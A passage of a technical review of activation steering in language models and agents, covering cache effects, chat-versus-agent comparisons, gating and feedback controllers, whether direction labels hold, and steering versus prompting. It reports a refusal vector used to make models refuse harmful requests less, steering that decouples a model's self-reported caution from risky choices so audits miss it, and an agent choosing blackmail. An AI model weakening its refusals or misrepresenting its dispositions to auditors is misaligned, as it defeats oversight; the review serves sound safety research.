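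*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gives an example of steering that affects later behaviour through the cache alone. Seven models read fixed text about several "zones" under different steering strengths, and the researchers switched the steering off before the models made a choice. The choices still depended on the earlier strength, and the effect generally grew when the models had read about each zone more often. In three models, the researchers also combined the keys from a steered cache with the values from an unsteered one, and the reverse. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B.

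In another test, steering had little effect through the cache. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at every paragraph break to reduce expressions of doubt. The researchers ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model, once with the steering and once without. For the 1% of tokens right after a steered break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. The steering could reach the other tokens only through the cache, and it changed their probabilities very little.

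These results are compatible, because *VERS* altered few cache entries while the zone experiment steered whole passages. Applying the vector to an agent at every token is more like the zone experiment. Averages over all tokens can also hide a large change at the few tokens where an agent chooses its next action.

### The same request in two formats

Most steering vectors come from chat, so an operator needs to know whether their strength carries over to agents. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, July 2026) compared the two settings by putting each harmful request, word for word, in both a plain chat prompt and a ReAct prompt, where the model writes a thought and an action and then receives an observation. The tool was a lookup that always returned the same value. Pinto built a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and used it to make the models refuse less often.

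The software re-encoded the whole transcript at every turn with steering still on, so outdated cache entries can't be the explanation. This doesn't isolate the effect of the transcript's text, because that would require re-encoding it without steering.

Pinto divided the change in refusals in the agent by the change in chat, so a ratio of 1 means equal effects. For all but one model, the ratio covers several steering strengths:

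| Model | Agent-to-chat ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 | 1.68 to 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.77 |
| Qwen2-7B (one strength) | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 | 0.92 to 1.43 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

Steering had a clearly larger effect in the agent than in chat for two models and a clearly smaller effect for one. For three others, the ratio between the two effects was not usable. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 97.5% of the requests in chat, and any steering strong enough to change that rate moved it all the way to the end of the scale.

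To find the source of the difference, Pinto added the parts of the agent prompt to Qwen2.5-7B one at a time. The instruction to write in the ReAct format accounted for essentially the whole increase, while the tool descriptions and the loop made no significant difference. Steering only before the first tool result reproduced 88% of the full effect, and steering only afterwards reproduced none. The change also came with the format in Gemma and Yi.

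The difference in this study is therefore mostly between two prompt formats, and it appears before the agent acts. Tasks with more steps and informative tools may add other differences. The study scored what the model wrote, using an automatic parser that agreed with human labels 83.8% of the time. It didn't measure whether the agent carried out the harmful request.

Pinto copied all the cached steered activations from the first prompt into a run that was otherwise unsteered. The refusal rate changed by only 2.5 points, compared with 50 points under continuous steering. This is nearly the reverse of Yap's result, in which steering only during decoding had no effect. The two studies used different models and behaviours, so neither prefill nor decoding is the right phase to steer in general.

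The steering vector still reached the later layers of the agent. In the three models measured, the shift along the steering direction at a fixed place in the system prompt was 83% to 116% as large in the agent as in chat. Pinto concludes that the direction persists in the agent and that the model responds to it differently. But the measurement was taken in the system prompt, so it doesn't show how large the shift was where the agent decided whether to refuse.

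### Why one ratio cannot show what changed

The first version of Pinto's study described these effects as "rescaled", as if the agent multiplied the chat effect by some number. A later revision argues that a ratio of effects at one steering strength can't show what changed, so it instead measures the shift in EC50, the strength that gives half the maximum effect. The term comes from pharmacology, where it refers to the dose of a drug.

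An invented dose-response curve illustrates the problem:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{1 + (\text{EC50}/\alpha)^4}.$$

Suppose EC50 is 2 in chat and 3 in the agent, and the two curves are otherwise the same:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Agent-to-chat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

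Testing only at $\alpha = 2$ would suggest that the agent had lost two-thirds of the steering effect, while testing only at $\alpha = 6$ would show almost no loss. The only change is that the curve has shifted, so the agent needs 1.5 times the steering strength for any given effect.

The ratio of 0.60 at $\alpha = 3$ could also come from an agent that has the same EC50 as chat, but whose effect can never exceed 60% of the effect in chat. Raising the strength by half solves the problem for the first agent, but no strength would be enough for the second. Averaging over several strengths, as in the table of six models, doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the average depends on which strengths it includes.

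EC50 isn't enough by itself either, because the possible effect depends on how the model behaves without steering. Unsteered, Yi refused 52 percentage points less often in the agent than in chat. The agent therefore refused at most 48% of the requests, so the vector had fewer refusals to remove, which may partly explain Yi's low ratio. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2-7B also refused over 30 points less often as agents but had ratios above 1. Comparisons should therefore report the unsteered rate and the maximum effect along with EC50.

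Directional ablation avoids part of the problem because it has no strength to calibrate. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the refusal direction had about the same effect in chat and in the agent (a ratio of 0.93), while adding a vector whose effect had been matched to the ablation in chat gave a ratio of 1.50. Pinto suggests that an added vector competes with everything else in the activations, and that the agent's context changes the outcome.

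### Long conversations and repetition

Agents often run for many turns, and software usually keeps the key-value cache between turns to save time. If every token receives the steering vector, each new token is steered directly and also attends to a growing number of steered keys and values in the cache. A steering strength that worked for one reply may then be too high. Pinto cites *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that this cache contamination makes persona steering deteriorate over a multi-turn dialogue.

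*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured a similar decline in Qwen3-8B. The researchers tuned each method on the first turn, then continued the conversation to 20 turns, keeping the cache throughout. They measured the share of replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept. With contrastive activation addition, this share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition loops. It fell only from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

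This shows that a first-turn test can greatly overstate how well steering works later. It is weaker evidence about what caused the decline, because a language model is likely to repeat a phrase that has already appeared five times in a transcript, even if its cache was computed without steering. Re-encoding the same conversations without steering would show how much of the decline came from the cache.

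*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) instead edits the cache once, after the prompt, and describes this as more stable than steering throughout generation. In an agent, though, the edit would disappear whenever the software re-encoded the transcript, so the operator would have to reapply it.

### Models that correct themselves

A model may also detect that its output has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated SAE features. They set the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100.

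In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, although the steering vector was still active. The new attempt scored 75, with a stray reference to the optics of light. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models each improved their answers in less than 1% of replies. No model restarted in any of 7,892 unsteered trials.

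To separate the effect of the text from that of the steering, McKenzie and colleagues then gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model without the vector. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs, and about 95% of its restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger corrections, and the vector made them rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

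The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. With steering still on, the model's text scored 54.5 for relevance after it had corrected itself, compared with 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 8.7 with no passage. The on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may account for the rest, or the model may have some internal means of resisting the vector. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction made restarts 25% less frequent, which gives the second explanation some support.

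A self-correction rate of 3.8% is low for one reply but could matter over a long agent run. If an agent had that chance of correcting itself at each of 20 steps, independently, it would do so at least once in 54% of runs. This estimate is rough, because an agent steered to search more may be less likely to correct itself, as extra searches look less out of place than a lecture on body positions. But agents often have instructions to check their work, which could make corrections more common. A line telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it went off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Such corrections could counteract a harmful vector, but also one that an operator added for safety.

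### When a vector stops working in a reasoning model

Many agents use models trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested whether steering works equally well in such a model. They used linear probes to find a direction for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. Changing $\alpha$ from 5 to −5 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct steadily raised the share of biased answers from 31% to 69% on the three types of bias to which the models were most vulnerable.

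They repeated this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same design trained to imitate a reasoning model. At all four layers they tried, the share of biased answers fluctuated within a 5-point range. A probe could still tell the two kinds of answer apart, so the information was present, but steering along the direction didn't control the answer.

The difference might arise because long reasoning gives a model more text in which to reconsider a biased first thought, or because EC50 had moved beyond the range of strengths tested. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that a recalibrated or more adaptive intervention would work. Steering can still work on a model trained to reason. *VERS* removed 99% of the expressions of doubt from one such model's answers, and the effect didn't fade over long answers.

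### Steering only the tokens that need it

A constant push keeps moving activations that are already where the operator wants them, which wastes effort and adds to the damage over many turns. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid this by checking each token first. They trained a linear classifier on honest and dishonest answers to get an honesty direction $\hat{v}$ of length one and a threshold $m$ between the two groups. A token's extent along the direction is $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$. If $\rho$ is at or above $m$, the token stays as it is. Below the threshold, they apply one of two rules:

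$$\text{target rule: } h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v}, \qquad \text{mirror rule: } h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}.$$

The target $s$ is the average extent of honest answers plus $\alpha$ standard deviations. The mirror rule with $\alpha = 1$ moves the token to the same distance on the other side of the threshold. With invented values of $m = 0$ and $s = 3$, the rules compare with a constant push of 3 as follows:

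| Extent before steering | Constant push | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row shows the main difference between the rules. A token just below the threshold gets a large push under the target rule and almost none under the mirror rule. This mattered in Llama-3.3-70B, where ordinary text unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the threshold. The target rule lowered the model's general abilities, while the mirror rule preserved them best.

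Herbster and colleagues also tested conversations of 5 and 10 turns in which the system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. All three methods restored the desired trait. Constant steering caused the most repetition, and the mirror rule caused the least. Constant steering also made the text less coherent in the 10-turn conversations.

On MASK, a benchmark that pushes models to lie, the honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and to 75.5% with the mirror rule. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice lowered its score to 46.2%. The vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule.

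The test most like an agent setting was Among Us, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates. When the researchers steered only the impostors, the crewmates' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The effect carried over to a long interaction between several agents. However, an impostor that plays badly for any reason also loses, so the win rate doesn't measure honesty alone. The researchers compared the steered impostors with unsteered ones, so it's unclear whether a constant push would have worked as well.

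### Gates that set the strength

A token gate replaces the sharp threshold with a strength between 0 and 1. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a classifier at each layer to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones. For simple vector addition, their rule becomes

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}},$$

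where $\theta$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias. Yang and colleagues' role steering scales the push in the same way. The toxicity gate needs only 32 sentences of each kind.

The researchers compared methods at the strongest setting that kept the loss of fluency and general knowledge within fixed limits. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the toxicity score was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with contrastive activation addition and 9.8% with the gate added. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were almost identical with and without the gate, at about 73%. Because the gate leaves harmless text unsteered, they could steer the rest more strongly.

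A gate's performance depends on how well its classifier picks the tokens to steer. In *GAPS* (2026), two token gates kept Gemma-3 4B's MMLU performance close to normal, but in Qwen-3 1.7B, one of them did worse at high strengths than steering every token. An agent's gate also has to handle tool results and structured commands, where a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may fail. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their role detector on the agents' own outputs.

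Some gates respond to the model's uncertainty instead of a concept. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) explains that these gates always lag by one token, because the model's uncertainty about the next token is known only after the layer where steering takes place. A gate that lags by one token could miss a decision to call a tool, which may depend on a single token.

### Feedback control

A thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating according to the error. Skifstad and colleagues apply the same idea to activations. Their rule at each layer is

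$$u = (\beta^* - h \cdot v)\,K v,$$

where $u$ is the vector to add and $v$ is the steering direction. This is the correction to a target extent $\beta^*$ described at the start, with a matrix $K$ that takes account of what the later layers will do to the push.

In Llama-3-8B, this reduced toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% and left the MMLU score about the same. But a controller can reach its target precisely and still damage other abilities. Steering Qwen2.5-32B towards truthfulness raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3% to 84.7%, but lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%.

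The controller uses the current token's activations to correct errors from one layer to the next. It has no information about whether the agent has just repeated a command or deleted the wrong file. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also works across layers, but Skifstad and colleagues point out that it computes its corrections in advance, so they don't respond to the current activation.

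Feedback over time is closer to what an agent needs. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to models that control robots. At each time step $t$, the controller measures the error $e_t$ between the desired and actual behaviour and sets the strength to

$$\alpha_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\,S_t + K_D\,\Delta_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of all errors so far and $\Delta_t$ is the change in the error since the previous step. The sum makes the controller push harder when an error persists, and the last term keeps the strength from changing too abruptly. With invented values of $K_P = 2$, $K_I = 0.5$ and $K_D = 1$, and errors of 1 and then 0.5, the second strength is $1 + 0.75 - 0.5 = 1.25$. The controller keeps the strength between 0 and 20, because stronger pushes made the robots worse at their tasks.

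The error in an LLM agent's behaviour is often hard to measure at each step, unlike a robot's speed. An agent that should have asked the user a question may seem to be doing well until the task fails ten steps later. The sum of past errors would not have included that mistake in time for the controller to push harder at the right step.

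## Does a steering direction mean what its name says?

Gates and controllers measure how far an activation extends along a direction and treat the result as an amount of honesty or toxicity. That is right only if the direction represents that trait. A vector added at constant strength can be useful even if it doesn't represent what its name says. One called "acts without asking" is useful if adding it reliably makes the agent ask fewer questions. But the name matters once an operator relies on it to predict what the vector will do in an untested situation.

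### Three claims behind one name

A researcher who names a direction may be making any of these claims:

- **People can read the property from the direction.** The evidence is a probe that works on new examples. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, adds a stricter test: researchers change the inputs that determine the property, and the same probe has to follow the change without retraining.
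- **Moving along the direction changes behaviour.** The evidence is an intervention, compared with random directions.
- **The model itself uses the direction to represent the property.** This needs evidence that the direction matters in unsteered runs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats two requirements for such tests: the intervention should affect all of the property and leave unrelated information alone.

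Steering along a direction may not change the behaviour its name suggests, even when a probe can read the named property from the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a true-or-false value perfectly, but small pushes along its direction produced no ordered change in how often the model answered truthfully. The unsteered rate was zero, so the test could detect only an increase. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied failures on medical tasks. Erasing a direction reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model relied on it, but steering along it did not correct the failures.

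If steering along a direction has no effect, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, unless the steering method has been shown to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested its method by steering towards a different answer at the point where the model was about to write one. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion.

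### The case for meaningful directions

Most steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that this is true of some concepts, from a strong version, that it is true of all or nearly all of them. The weak version is enough for steering if it holds for the concept being steered, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence for one concept doesn't establish it for another. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle rather than along a single direction.

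Several results described earlier would be surprising if directions had no meaning. The "calls a tool" vector worked both when added and when subtracted, and it carried over to new tools. Ablating the features for one language barely affected the others.

Work on single neurons adds evidence from a different source. A neuron in an MLP step has an activation $a_i$, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector $w_i$. The step adds their products to the residual stream:

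$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i.$$

Each $w_i$ is thus a steering vector that the model already applies to itself, with a strength that depends on the context. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a November post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested these vectors in open-weight models. They chose neurons by what activates each one and what it contributes to the output, without labelled examples or further training. Steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

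This is good evidence that the directions are meaningful, because the researchers named each vector before steering with it, rather than fitting it to the behaviour. Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), independent work from the interpretability company Goodfire, reaches a similar view, describing neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

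A feature's name can depend on whether it describes the inputs that activate the feature or the feature's effect on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John. Features with similar descriptions can also differ in effect. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one feature per group had a steering effect on a given prompt.

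### One vector, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steered for four tasks, only one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task.

If a direction represents one concept, moving further along it should produce more of that concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts. Hewitt's vectors meet neither expectation. Someone who tested the first vector at only one strength would see a selective effect and give the vector a sensible name, but the name would not describe what the vector does at the other three strengths.

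The layers above a steered activation aren't linear, so nothing in their mathematics prevents this. Let $x$ be the extent along the vector. Three ReLU units can compute

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + \text{ReLU}(x-3),$$

which is zero up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$ and is zero again from $x = 3$. Other units could respond to other ranges. Similarly, $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is zero when the activation moves by 1 along either of two directions and positive when it moves along both.

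One could object that gradient descent found unnatural vectors, which a difference of means would not produce. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. The reply is fair, but better steering does not settle what a vector represents. A difference of means at least reflects how the model's activations differ on real text. Hewitt's experiments show that selective steering at one strength is not enough to establish that a vector represents a concept. They don't establish how often ordinary vectors behave this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

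### When a label holds at only one strength

SAE features are a useful test of whether a steering direction's name describes its effect, because nobody trained them to steer. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested features at many strengths, alone and in combination, and compared them with random directions. Researchers more often label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then steer with it at one typical strength.

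In Gemma-2-2B, one feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", with a note about comparisons to humans. Steering it at −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, which fits the label. But it also raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The text was as varied as normal.

A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice at a steering strength of +500, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. The usual detector for broken text flagged none of the 96. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already degraded at the strengths where they might appear.

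Suppressing any one of three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder", left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact at a strength of −500. Suppressing all three together replaced the content with placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations equally did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other matched sets of three features never did. None of the labels suggests that the model needs these features to write about everyday topics such as tomato soup. The result also weakens any test that ablates only one direction, because the remaining ones may compensate.

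### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

A label can also be wrong because the feature detects words that usually accompany a concept rather than the concept itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated words or phrases into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the combination.

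The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro try to write two kinds of counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features: text that activated the feature without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Common triggers were phrases such as "Let's break down" and "We are given".

Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training favours such cues because it penalises active features. One feature can represent a recurring word like "wait", while reasoning takes many forms and would need several features. But their criteria are strict enough that a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would fail. The 45% to 90% includes features that respond only slightly to the inserted words, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The results also don't rule out reasoning spread over many features.

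In agent transcripts, a feature labelled "planning" may respond to the phrase "First, I need to", which an agent can write before a bad plan as well as a good one.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

Suppose the relevant part of a model's output depends only on the sum of two activation entries. The steering vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ then have the same effect on it, although they are at right angles. Nobody could tell from that part of the output which, if either, the model uses.

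Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. For a small push, the output scores are approximately

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the scores change with the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. There are infinitely many such alternatives whenever one $v_0$ exists. $J$ changes with the prompt, however, so whether the same $v_0$ is harmless on all prompts is an empirical question.

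One study tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference to the measured trait. But the random vector had length one, and the study's formula does not scale the steering vector to the same length. If the steering vector was much longer, adding the random vector barely changed it.

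In their comparison of two extraction methods, vectors from a difference of means and from principal component analysis had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, yet led to similar trait scores. The test compares one steered output with the other, so two vectors that both did very little would also pass. This is a particular concern for the pair at −0.54, whose vectors point in partly opposite directions. The mathematical point stands, but the experiments support it less strongly than they seem to.

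### What a model says about risk and what it does

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough test of a single label. It compares nine ways of building a "risk-taking" vector in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3.

Two tasks measured behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it chooses how many times to pump a balloon. Each extra card or pump can earn more but risks a loss. Two questionnaires measured self-description. The BFI-44 covers general personality, and DOSPERT contains direct questions about willingness to do risky things.

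The researchers steered in both directions with each vector and measured the difference in the model's answer probabilities. They divided this by the standard deviation of the same measure for random directions, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 such units from the random average. The table gives median effects:

| Source of the vector | Ways of building it | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
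|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Commands; statements of intent | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | Difference of means; linear probe | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | Risky activities; thrill-seeking; answers written in a bold persona | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | One whole profile; five single-trait vectors combined | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions and profiles changed the models' questionnaire answers about themselves but had no clear effect on their choices in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task. Increasing the steering strength didn't change this. Vectors built from the models' own choices clearly affected behaviour in all 16 combinations but had little effect on the questionnaire answers.

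Only task instructions seemed to affect both, and much of that effect came from their wording. For example, an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible is about large numbers as well as risk. The researchers built 12 directions for such shortcuts and removed them from the vectors. Task-instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from random steering at any strength, while own-choice vectors kept 74%.

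But "risk-taking" is a doubtful name for the own-choice vectors too, since they kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. The researchers built them by contrasting situations where the model would turn over many cards with those where it would turn over few. The many-card situations probably include many boards where turning cards is fairly safe. The vectors may therefore represent "this is a good board", and in that case adding them would make the model turn over more cards without changing its attitude to risk.

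The directions for reports and for choices were nearly at right angles. Removing the directions that affect one from the vectors for the other left 92% to 102% of the effect. Different directions could also produce the same behaviour. Task-instruction and own-choice vectors both affected choices, and removing each group's directions from the other left about 92% of those effects. This supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion better than their own experiments do.

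The separation was less complete later in the computation. Ablating the other groups' directions from the model's activations at every layer, rather than only from the vector, reduced the effects to between 32% and 61%. Some later processing may be shared, although such broad ablation can also disrupt the model's ability to answer.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a behaviour vector $B$ with a self-report vector $S$:

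$$v = \text{normalise}\left[(1-\beta)\,B + s\,\beta\,S\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the mix and $s$ is 1 or −1. With $s = 1$, reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. With $s = -1$, they moved in opposite directions in 77%, and in at least 69% for every model. A model can thus describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, so an auditor can't rely on a questionnaire to detect what steering has done to its conduct.

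The study covers one trait and single decisions, not trajectories. Vectors built from descriptions can change behaviour. Anthropic's emotion vectors, for example, came from short stories and changed how often an agent chose blackmail. Still, researchers should test how a vector built from statements such as "I act independently" affects actions before they name it after independent action.

### Tests for an agent's direction

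Suppose a researcher builds a vector from moments when an agent acted and moments when it asked its user a question, and wants to call it "acts without asking". Several other names might fit the same data, and each needs its own test:

| What the vector may represent instead | How to check |
|---|---|
| The format of a tool call | Change the call format, and insert typical words and brackets into transcripts where the agent asks |
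| "This request is clear" | Combine clear and unclear requests with instructions to go ahead or to check first; the reading should follow the agent's conduct when clarity stays the same |
| Giving up | Count completed actions as well as questions |
| Running code, or another favourite action | Use tasks that need different tools, and remove the "runs code" direction from the vector |
| A general disturbance | Compare with random directions that distort the activations equally |
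| A different disposition at another strength | Test many strengths in both directions, and check the text for repetition |

Passing all of these tests would justify using the name to predict the vector's effects. To show that the agent uses the direction, the researcher could swap naturally occurring values between matched runs. Suppose the activation's component along the unit direction $d$ is 3 just before the agent acts in one run, and −1 just before it asks a question in another. Adding $4d$ in the second run gives it the first run's value and changes nothing else at that point. If the agent now acts in the second run, and the reverse swap makes it ask in the first, its decision probably depends partly on this direction. Equally large swaps along other directions should have less effect.

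If a swap fails, the researcher should first check whether a larger intervention at the same place can change the action. If ablation fails, the researcher should next ablate the direction together with others that reduce questions, in case they compensate. A vector that passes only the behavioural tests can still have an accurate name, such as "reduces questions in this model at strengths from 1 to 3".

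## How does steering compare with prompting?

An operator who wants an agent to ask fewer questions doesn't need a steering vector if a sentence in the prompt works as well. Published comparisons disagree about how often it does. In their 2025 survey, Wehner and colleagues found 24 papers that compared steering with prompting, and steering controlled the behaviour better in 75% of them. (Their table lists 18 wins and 7 losses, which adds up to 25, but the share is about the same.) *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark they single out as thorough, found that prompting worked better for concrete content, such as references to a particular subject.

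AxBench tests 500 concepts. A judge LLM gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reproduce the benchmark's scores for two Gemma models:

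| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

### Why the comparisons disagree

Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers about steering. Researchers who propose a steering method have more reason to tune it carefully than to improve the competing prompt. Methods that lost to a prompt may also be less likely to be published. And counting papers gives a test of one behaviour the same weight as a test of 500 concepts.

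The choice of task can change the result too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, set goals at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broad goal is to express it in any way, the middle one is to express it through self-directed choices, and the exact one is to include the word "self-authored". These are the average scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of 4, across goals for personality, sentiment and language:

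| Method | Broad goal | Middle goal | Exact goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The simplest steering vector did as well as the prompt on broad goals but had almost no effect on exact ones. Steering can therefore perform about as well as prompting in a paper on sentiment or personality, yet far worse on a benchmark of concrete content.

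The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into the prompt. On broad personality goals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference of means scored 2.58, while a plain instruction scored 2.46. Adding three examples to the prompt raised its score to 3.25. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) searched for good steering settings but used the average of five prompts as its baseline, which is easier to beat than the best of the five. Steering matched or beat this baseline on coarse concepts but stayed below it on fine-grained ones.

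Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. When Braun and colleagues used both methods to control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries, steering had a stronger effect than prompting in small models and about the same effect in larger ones. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more. Evidence that steering beats prompting in a model with 1 billion parameters is therefore only weak evidence that it would do so in the larger models people would choose for difficult agent tasks.

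### What a prompt does to the activations

A prompt also changes a model's activations, so researchers can test how closely a steering vector reproduces that change. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six open-weight models the same texts or images under two different prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the input, then looked for a single rule that would turn the activation under one prompt into the activation under the other for every text or image.

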